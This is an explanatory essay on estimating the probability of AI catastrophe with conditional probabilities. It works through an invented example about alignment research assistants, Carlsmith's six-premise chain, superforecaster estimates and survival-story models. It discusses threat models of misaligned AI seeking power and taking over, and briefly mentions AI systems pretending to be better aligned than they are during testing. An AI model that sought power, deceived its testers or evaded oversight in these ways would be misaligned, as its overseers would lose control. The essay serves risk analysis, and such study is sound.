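# Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe from conditional probabilities and the effect of AI research assistants

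## What the models estimate and how their parts combine

Researchers, forecasters and philosophers sometimes estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. In these discussions, "advanced AI" usually means systems so capable that they might well succeed if they tried to take control away from people. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. The estimates are instead subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows.

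Some people estimate the probability of AI catastrophe directly. Others break the question into smaller ones and calculate the probability from their answers. One group of calculations focuses on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users want. People using this approach estimate how likely systems are to do this without any special breakthrough. If a breakthrough is needed, they also estimate how likely researchers are to have AI assistants that can do alignment research before anyone deploys dangerous systems, and how likely the researchers are to succeed with and without those assistants.

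### Why people split the question

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He gave numbers mostly because he thought they communicated his guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and made it easier for people to disagree productively. Splitting the estimate into parts also makes disagreements easier to discuss. Two people whose totals are 5% and 50% have little to talk about until they break those totals down. They may then find that they agree about how hard alignment is and differ only over whether a misaligned system could do lasting harm, which is a narrower question that some evidence might bear on.

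*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied two tools from risk analysis to the case of an AI that improves itself repeatedly and then seizes control. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and influence diagrams show which decisions and conditions affect which others. The paper mainly provided a structure to which someone could later add numbers.

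An estimate split into several conditional probabilities still relies on guesses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) warns that data on unprecedented risks are scarce or unreliable, and that such a many-sided threat is hard to quantify at all. Modelers must also choose how many premises to use. Some people worry that assigning conditional probabilities to a long list of premises introduces its own biases. Carlsmith acknowledges this worry but adds that too short a list can hide how many things must all happen.

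### Fixing the outcome and the date

"Catastrophe" needs a definition before any probabilities are multiplied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, which could happen even to a large and prosperous population. The endpoints overlap (extinction also ends human influence), so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice.

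Estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a short explainer, cites a median expert estimate of 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of the population within five years, and 3% for AI causing extinction. The medians for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, are 2% and 0.4%. These figures are second-hand. Within each group, the stricter definition cuts the estimate to a quarter or a fifth.

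Takeover and extinction also need separate estimates. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. Given a takeover, the author guesses that literal extinction is about 25% likely and that the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. The main reason extinction is not more likely is that an AI with access to the resources of space would give up only a minute fraction of them by keeping humans alive, so even a faint motive to do so might be enough. The author thinks such a motive is perhaps 85% likely, while a reader who replied to the notes could not go above 10–15%. Both figures are guesses on a topic that the author calls very speculative, and choosing one over the other can change an estimate of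 extinction risk several-fold.

Surveys often run endpoints together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses a question that an earlier survey put to AI researchers, on how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question joins two endpoints, has no date in it, and does not ask people to suppose that anyone builds advanced AI. Part of that enormous spread may come from people who filled in these blanks differently. (Kauk's own interest was in how language models answer the same question. Their median was 10%, though Kauk suspects that they echo published polls.)

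A question that includes a date can still be ambiguous about the period it covers. The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* answers a question from the Future Fund, a grant-maker, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. The question could mean the probability, given AGI by 2070, that an AI catastrophe *ever* happens or that one happens *by 2070*. The essay uses the first reading. If AGI arrived in 2065 and a catastrophe followed in 2075, only the first reading would count it. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule that researchers cannot directly combine estimates that differ in endpoint, time horizon or the event they are conditional on.

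In this worked example, all of the numbers are invented. Catastrophe means that misaligned AI permanently takes control from humanity within ten years of the first deployment of advanced AI. The estimate assumes that someone builds advanced AI.

### Conditional probability and a small tree

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. P(Y | X) stands for the probability of Y given X, and it equals P(X and Y) divided by P(X). Rearranging gives the multiplication rule:

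P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

With a third event, the rule becomes P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y). This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out about their own calculation, the events don't have to be independent, because each factor already takes account of the events before it. The usual mistake is to multiply by the probability of Y on its own instead of the probability of Y given X.

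The law of total probability deals with outcomes that can come about in more than one way. Either X happens or it does not, so

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X)

The example has five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the supposition that | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Default intent alignment: ordinary training and ordinary safety work yield advanced AI that tries to do what its developers or users want, with no further breakthrough | someone builds advanced AI | 0.4 |
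| A | Assistant availability: researchers have, and use, AI systems able and willing to do useful alignment research before anyone deploys dangerous systems | alignment did not come by default | 0.6 |
| s1 | Assisted success rate: researchers solve alignment in time | alignment did not come by default, and assistants are available | 0.6 |
| s0 | Unassisted success rate: researchers solve alignment in time | alignment did not come by default, and assistants are not available | 0.25 |
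| h | Harm given failure: catastrophe follows | developers have deployed misaligned advanced AI | 0.5 |

Each letter serves both for the event and for its probability. The difference s1 − s0 is the assistance effect, here 35 percentage points.

If alignment does not come by default, researchers have to solve it, and they may or may not have AI research assistants.

```
Alignment did not come by default
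├── Assistants available (0.6)
│   ├── Solved (0.6)        0.6 × 0.6  = 0.36
│   └── Not solved (0.4)    0.6 × 0.4  = 0.24
└── No assistants (0.4)
    ├── Solved (0.25)       0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10
    └── Not solved (0.75)   0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30
```

Multiplying the probabilities along a branch uses the chain rule, and adding the results for branches that end in the same outcome uses the law of total probability. Researchers succeed in 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46 of these futures and fail in the remaining 0.54. The overall success rate of 0.46 is an average of s1 and s0, weighted by A.

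### The basic formula

To get from the tree to a risk of catastrophe, start with default alignment and split on it:

P(catastrophe) = D × P(catastrophe | D) + (1 − D) × P(catastrophe | not D)

The example's catastrophe is a takeover by misaligned AI. If alignment came by default there is no misaligned AI to take over, so the first term is zero. (A broader definition of catastrophe would not permit this step.) What remains is the case where alignment did not come by default. There the probability that researchers fail is one minus the blended success rate, and h is the probability that failure ends in catastrophe. Putting these together:

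P(catastrophe) = (1 − D) × [1 − (A × s1 + (1 − A) × s0)] × h

That last step makes two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that developers will deploy the system even if they fail to solve alignment. Developers who know they have failed might hold it back, and anyone who expects this would need to add a factor for it. The second is that h is the same whether or not the researchers had assistants. A failed effort with assistants might leave everyone falsely confident and so make h higher. If h were 0.6 in that case instead of 0.5, the risk would be about 1.4 percentage points higher.

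In the table, A, s1 and s0 all apply only to futures in which alignment did not come by default, and those futures are presumably the harder ones. Someone who estimates s1 and s0 by asking how often researchers would solve alignment across all possible futures will give too high an answer, because the easy futures are already counted in D.

The value of A needs the same care. Someone who thinks assistants are, in general, 60% likely to arrive in time can enter 0.6 here only if their availability doesn't depend on whether AI systems are aligned by default. The example provisionally assumes this, but assistants are trained in much the same way as the systems researchers hope to align, so if that training goes wrong, the assistants may be unwilling or untrustworthy too.

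### Working through the numbers

With the invented values the formula gives 0.6 × 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.162, a risk of 16.2%. (The mean answer in the researchers' survey was also 16.2%. That is an accident.)

In 1,000 imagined futures where someone builds advanced AI, alignment comes by default in 400. Researchers have AI assistants in 360 of the other 600, and they solve alignment in 216 of those and fail in 144. In the 240 without assistants, they solve it in 60 and fail in 180. Half of the 324 failures end in catastrophe. Of those 162 catastrophes, 90, or more than half, come from the futures without assistants, although those are the smaller group.

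Without any assistants at all, A is zero and the risk is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 22.5%. So the prospect of assistance removes 6.3 points. There is a direct way to that figure:

Reduction in risk = (1 − D) × A × (s1 − s0) × h = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.063

An assistance effect of 35 points lowers the total risk by only 6.3 points, because assistance changes the result only when three other conditions hold. Alignment must not have come by default, the assistants must arrive in time, and failure must be the kind that ends in catastrophe. In the example, the probability that all three hold is 0.18, and 0.18 × 35 is 6.3. Even if assistants were certain to arrive in time, the risk would fall no lower than 12%.

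In the example, the risk is most sensitive to h. Raising h by ten points adds 3.2 points to the risk, while the same increase lowers the risk by 2.7 points for D, 1.8 for s1, and 1.2 for s0. For A, it lowers the risk by only about one point, because A only moves futures from the unassisted success rate to the assisted one. These figures hold only near the example's values. If s1 were 0.9, A would matter almost twice as much.

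The total alone does not show any of this. Imagine a second person who thinks alignment is 82% likely to come by default, gives researchers only a 10% chance of achieving it otherwise, with or without assistants, and is sure that failure means catastrophe. This person's estimate of the risk is 0.18 × 0.9 × 1, or 16.2%, the same as in the example, but they think research assistants do not reduce it at all.

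Changing the outcome or the condition takes one more multiplication. Multiplying the 16.2% chance of takeover by 25%, the estimate in the Redwood Research notes for extinction given takeover, gives about a 4% chance of extinction. That extinction could come long after the ten-year window, since the notes count deaths up to 300 years after a takeover. The 16.2% is also conditional on somebody building advanced AI. If the chance of that by some chosen date were 80% (another invented number), the probability that someone builds it by then and that a catastrophe follows within ten years would be about 13%.

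### What the formula leaves out

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the five values. People can account for it by trying many values, for instance in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each input at random. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether these five parts and the links between them are the right ones, and varying the values doesn't reduce it.

The formula's most obvious gap is misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and the formula includes only misalignment. An intent-aligned system does what its user wants, and some users want to build weapons or seize power, so the 400 futures with default alignment are safe only from misaligned AI. If we widen the definition of catastrophe to permanent loss of control by any route, and assume a 2% chance of such a loss through misuse in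 every future that escapes takeover by misaligned AI, the total rises from 16.2% to 17.9%. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk that encourages listeners to form their own estimate, also concentrates on bad AI agents taking control of the future, but tells anyone who wants an overall guess to consider the other scenarios too.

The formula also leaves out gradual disempowerment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* separates decisive risks from accumulative ones, and the formula fits the decisive kind because it describes a single failure followed by a takeover. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another because AI systems seem to do the job better. Each step may be reasonable, but Sienicki and Sienicki describe how the institutions through which people could object or reverse course might weaken along the way, until no realistic means of restoring human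 influence is left. They include a separate term for existential outcomes that occur without a civilisation-scale catastrophe first, and say that dropping it requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Carlsmith similarly notes that catastrophes from power-seeking AI can happen without all of his premises being true, so an estimate built on them is a lower bound.

The formula also treats alignment as a single problem that "the researchers" either solve or do not, but several developers may build advanced AI. If one group's solution reaches all of them, the blended rate of 0.46 still applies. At the other extreme, if three developers must each solve the problem separately, with independent chances of 0.46, and one failure is enough to put the world at risk, all three succeed only about 10% of the time and the total risk rises to 27%. That figure is probably too high, because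 two developers' aligned systems might help contain the third's misaligned one, which would lower h.

Repeated attempts can raise or lower the estimate. Developers release new generations of systems, and a method that works on one may not work on the next. If three generations each carry an independent risk of 16.2%, the combined risk is 41%. But an AI system might attempt a takeover and fail, perhaps after doing a lot of damage, which would give people a warning and a second chance. If such warnings let people stop half of the takeovers that would otherwise succeed, h would drop to 0.25 and the risk to 8.1%.

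## Catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen

In the basic formula, catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong. Many arguments for AI risk have the same structure, usually with more steps.

Like any estimate split into parts, a chain lets critics say which step they reject. Because every step must happen, the total is the product of the steps' probabilities, which can't be larger than its smallest factor. Someone who gives one step a 5% chance must therefore put the total at 5% or less, even if every other step is certain. Stopping any one step is also enough to prevent the catastrophe, so people trying to prevent it have several places to intervene.

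Different steps also call for different evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examines separate claims that correspond closely to the steps of Carlsmith's argument. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test existing models for that knowledge. Another claim is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which researchers can't determine by testing models.

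### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument's six premises all concern what happens by 2070.

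| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
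| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the premises. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have.

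The first figure is his forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

Carlsmith thinks serious failures are more likely than not if the incentives are strong and alignment is hard, because some of the many developers will take the risk and others will feel pressure to keep up. He puts the probability at 65% rather than higher partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to act. He gives only 40% to the fifth premise, that these failures would grow until humans lose power, because a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of that. He says he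 has not thought very much about the sixth premise.

These figures date from April 2021. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Fairly small changes to them would be enough to produce that total. Adding ten points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

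He also tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much more difficult, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because it also covers futures without strong incentives to build APS systems, in which he thinks misaligned ones would less often look attractive. The two figures are consistent if he gives the difficulty premise about a 15% chance in those futures. He wrote the short version partly to check whether splitting up the risk like this biases estimates downward, an objection that also appears in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The check is weak because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

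Only some of the steps can be checked. By 2070 people will know whether anyone can build APS systems, and they should have a rough idea of the damage. The third premise is much harder to settle, because it compares the difficulty of two engineering projects, and developers may have seriously attempted only one of them. The sixth is mostly a question of values. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, though he warns that very precise wording can leave out relevant scenarios.

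### Where alignment sits in the chain

Carlsmith's third premise concerns practical alignment, which is a lower standard than full alignment. A system meets it if it avoids unintended power-seeking on the inputs it actually receives after deployment. Developers could achieve this by getting the system's objectives right, limiting its capabilities or controlling its circumstances. He thinks full alignment would be very difficult with anything like current machine learning, in which developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. He is much less sure that practical alignment would be so difficult. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the systems successfully pretend to be better aligned than they are.

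The chain has no separate step for alignment by default or for AI research assistants. The third premise could be false because ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, or because decades of research have made a hard problem manageable. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and his 60% chance that the premise is false covers both cases. In explaining his 40%, he mentions that future technology, including AI, might strengthen the monitoring and other constraints around a system, but the chain doesn't show how much such help lowers the 5%.

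Comparing Carlsmith's estimate with the invented example requires leaving out three of his six premises. The example assumes that someone builds advanced AI, so the first two are unnecessary. It also counts the takeover itself as the catastrophe, so the sixth is unnecessary. Multiplying the remaining probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 10.4%, compared with 16.2% in the example. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, whereas the example allows ten years from the first deployment.

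The third premise is also ambiguous. Participants in a workshop on a software version of Carlsmith's model took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They thought the argument worked best on this reading. But this reading allows for careful developers alongside reckless competitors, and the careful developers' aligned systems might help with defence. Another reader might take the premise to mean that every APS system is misaligned, which would be much more dangerous.

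In the example, researchers failed to solve alignment in 324 of 1,000 futures. Suppose that every advanced system is misaligned in 180 of these, and that the other 144 contain a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. Suppose also that takeover happens in 70% of the futures where every system is misaligned and in 25% of those with a mixture. (These numbers are also invented.) That makes 126 takeovers plus 36, or 162, the same total as before.

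Someone who reads the premise as "at least one" puts the chance of misalignment at 32.4% and the chance of takeover given misalignment at 50%, which gives 16.2%. Someone who reads it as "every one" uses 18% and 70%, gets 12.6%, and misses the 36 takeovers that happen in mixed worlds. A panel whose members read the premise differently can make a worse error by multiplying one member's 32.4% by another's 70% to get 22.7%, an estimate neither member holds.

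Several participants wanted to split the premise into two questions: how likely developers are to build misaligned systems, and how hard it is to create aligned ones. The group also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage to require in some scenarios. An AI system that people trust might gain power entirely legally and do no obvious damage along the way.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

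In September 2022, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. It classed ten of them as AI experts. Each forecaster worked alone at first, but the company later posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another's views and others added their judgments. Everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith compares the final medians with his own figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the project.

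| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the figures above* | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
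| *Overall answer* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice his 21%. They are much more optimistic about what follows. Even if misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, they give only a 5% chance that the systems go on to disempower humanity, while Carlsmith gives 40%. Replacing their 5% with his 40% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 1.7%.

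So the two sides disagree mostly about whether people could contain a misaligned system after it had started to do serious harm, and less about how hard alignment is. In the basic formula, that question belongs to h, and better alignment research would do little to settle it. The two sides also differ widely on the sixth premise, though Carlsmith regards it as substantially a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without that premise, his risk estimate is 5.4% and the forecasters' is 0.5%.

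Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In the 2022 round, answers to the fourth premise ranged from 0.001% to 100%, and most of the overall answers were between zero and 15%. Some people's overall answers were also far from the product of their answers to the premises. The six premise answers of the AI expert who gave 15% overall multiply to 0.4%, and those of another who gave 5% overall multiply to less than 0.01%. These two may have been counting catastrophes that don't involve all six steps, or they may have lost track of what they were meant to assume in each question.

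At group level, the product of the median answers for each step was three times the median overall answer when people worked alone, but only a fifth of it by May 2023. Part of this mismatch arises because the person with the median answer on one step usually isn't the person with the median answer on the next, so multiplying the medians can give a total that hardly anyone holds. Asking each person for an overall answer avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which steps people disagree about.

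Changing the question moved the superforecasters too. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, supposing it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to human extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, more than double their overall answer on Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline may account for part of the increase, and the chain of six steps is also gone. (They had given APS systems an 80% chance by the same date. Carlsmith points out that the two thresholds have different definitions, but wonders whether that justifies so large a gap.)

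Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The reviewers' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their track record is less proven. That doubt seems fair, but it applies equally to his own estimates.

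### Four ways to survive

Each step that could fail is a way humanity could survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways one of these premises could fail.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
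- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail. People who study accidents call this a Swiss cheese model, because each layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

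The definitions differ from Carlsmith's. The period is a few thousand years, and failing to survive means extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity would count as having survived if AI systems governed the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, whereas the invented example counts that future as a catastrophe.

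All four stories face difficulties. A technical plateau would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI, and the danger may not require superhuman systems if millions of human-level ones end up running much of the economy and its weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who would each gain by carrying on, and it would have to last for millennia. The alignment story requires only that AI systems be indifferent to humanity, but indifferent systems may still come into conflict with people over resources. If an AI flew off into space, its developer would presumably build another one. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and small risks add up over millennia. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 years.

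Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by giving each story a probability of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplying the probabilities of failure. They repeat this calculation for several imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
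| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

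None of these people's numbers comes from data. The exercise mainly shows how confident someone has to be to dismiss the risk, and Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. Whether they are right depends on what counts as significant. With four equally reliable layers, each needs about a 53% chance of success to keep the risk below 5%, and about 68% to keep it below 1%. Neither figure seems unreasonable. Such figures are harder to justify for the later layers, because they have to hold even when every earlier layer has failed.

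One cause can make more than one layer fail. As Cappelen and colleagues say, AI systems locked in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control. If the moderate optimist decided that oversight had only a 20% chance of working after alignment had failed, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

Working on one layer can also weaken another, so someone who improves one factor in the product can't assume that the others will stay the same. For example, a serious accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm people, development continues, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any particular accident may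 do little to bring about a ban and would itself cause harm.

The survival stories don't correspond one-to-one to the terms of the basic formula. The alignment story covers both alignment by default and alignment that researchers achieve later, with or without AI assistants. It also includes systems that ignore their users' wishes, provided they leave humanity alone. Oversight would mostly lower h.

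### A chain that separates default alignment

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A 2025 essay against the book responds with a chain of steps, including a separate step for whether AI is aligned by default. The author lists five things that could prevent the catastrophe, in which misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and estimates how likely each is to work if the others don't.

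| What could prevent it | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Place in the basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | None, since the formula assumes that someone does |
| Ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 30% | D |
| Researchers solve alignment some other way | 70% | 30% | A, s1 and s0 combined |
| People shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% | Part of h |
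| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | Part of h |

The result is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The author considers this an appallingly high risk, and separately estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The chain is at least a good argument against near-certainty of catastrophe. Someone who gives each of the five safeguards a 90% chance of failing still gets only a 59% chance of catastrophe, so anyone almost certain of catastrophe must be almost certain that every safeguard fails.

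This author's estimates are more hopeful than the invented example's at every point. Raising D from 0.4 to 0.7 halves the example's risk from 16.2% to 8.1%. Raising the researchers' overall success rate from 0.46 to 0.7 lowers it to 4.5%. The last two steps together are equivalent to reducing h from 0.5 to 0.32, which lowers the risk to 2.9%. The 10% chance that nobody builds such systems accounts for the rest of the difference.

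Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. When discussing near misses, the author puts the odds of a shutdown at about 50%, which would make the total 3.2%. The definition of default alignment causes a bigger problem. The essay defines catastrophic misalignment by default to mean that a superintelligence built with roughly current methods *would* kill or disempower everyone. Taken literally, that already implies that it could, so the 20% in the last step would double-count the chance that it couldn't. The author presumably means that the superintelligence would try.

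The first 70% is based largely on how well training seems to work on current models. Many of the other ways the author hopes to solve alignment use similar tools, including more reinforcement learning in more varied environments and reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. If alignment by default had failed, some of those tools would probably be less trustworthy than they seem now. Lowering the second 70% to 40% for that reason would double the risk, to 5.2%.

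That second 70% also combines the three parts of the basic formula that concern research assistants. The author expects the assistants to help, and predicts some years in which AI systems can contribute to alignment research. But the essay has no separate probabilities that the assistants arrive in time, that researchers succeed with them, and that researchers succeed without them, so very different beliefs about these three can produce the same 70%.

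| A | s1 | s0 | Overall success rate | Risk now | Risk with no assistants | Risk if assistants are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2.6% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Any value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

All the values of A, s1 and s0 here are invented. Suppose a funder could guarantee that assistants reach alignment researchers in time. If the assistants had only a 0.5 chance of arriving in time without the guarantee, and they raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the guarantee cuts the risk by about two-thirds. If they don't change the success rate, the guarantee doesn't reduce the risk. The essay's 70% is consistent with both cases.

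## Survival as a series of successes that must all happen

Some writers think that survival requires many things to go right and that a single failure could be fatal. They would therefore estimate the chance of survival by multiplying the probabilities of the successes. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps to catastrophe assumes the opposite, that humanity survives if any one of the steps fails to happen.

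An estimate can change greatly depending on whether someone lists steps to catastrophe or successes that survival requires. Suppose someone lists five steps to catastrophe and gives each a moderate-sounding 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8%. If the same person instead lists five required successes and gives each a 60% chance, 7.8% is the chance of survival and the risk is 92.2%.

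An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough to cause it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies Carlsmith's model of catastrophe as conjunctive and Nate Soares's as disjunctive. If catastrophe is disjunctive, survival is conjunctive, because it requires avoiding every route to catastrophe.

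### What has to go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%, and lists what he thinks survival requires. A strategy for using AI to make the world safe has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build an aligned system, probably because it is years ahead of its rivals or because they are all cautious too. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and the technology must not leak.

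The list is long partly because one developer's success isn't enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares says somebody has to use AI in a way that decisively prevents any other AI system from destroying the world. Until then, each new developer could still cause the catastrophe the others avoided.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland similarly thinks people should approach AI like players of strategy board games, who often aim for a position from which they would be confident of winning. For AI, that might mean the major developers have slowed down and weaker, aligned systems watch for dangerous ones. He worries that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular group of AI systems will disempower humanity, rather than whether *every* developer will avoid deploying such systems. If 20 developers each had an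 independent 95% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them would is only 36%.

Carlsmith replied that aiming for a good future in general would include misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI, though he agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's figure.

*P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023) puts the risk at about 90% if someone builds AGI. It lists four unsolved problems: giving AI systems the right goals, making sure they actually adopt those goals, preventing misuse, and coordinating the groups that have powerful AI. An approach that helps with one or two of these leaves the others unsolved, and the author thinks any remaining flaw could be fatal once AI is superhuman. The author therefore calls doom the default outcome.

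Such defaults are conditional. The author is fairly hopeful that people can stop anyone from building AGI. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a shorter series of successes, in which one success doesn't guarantee the next. People have to decide what AI systems should be aligned with, developers have to build systems that meet that standard, and society has to remain safe once many such systems interact with people and institutions. The basic formula omits the last stage and counts every future with aligned AI as safe.

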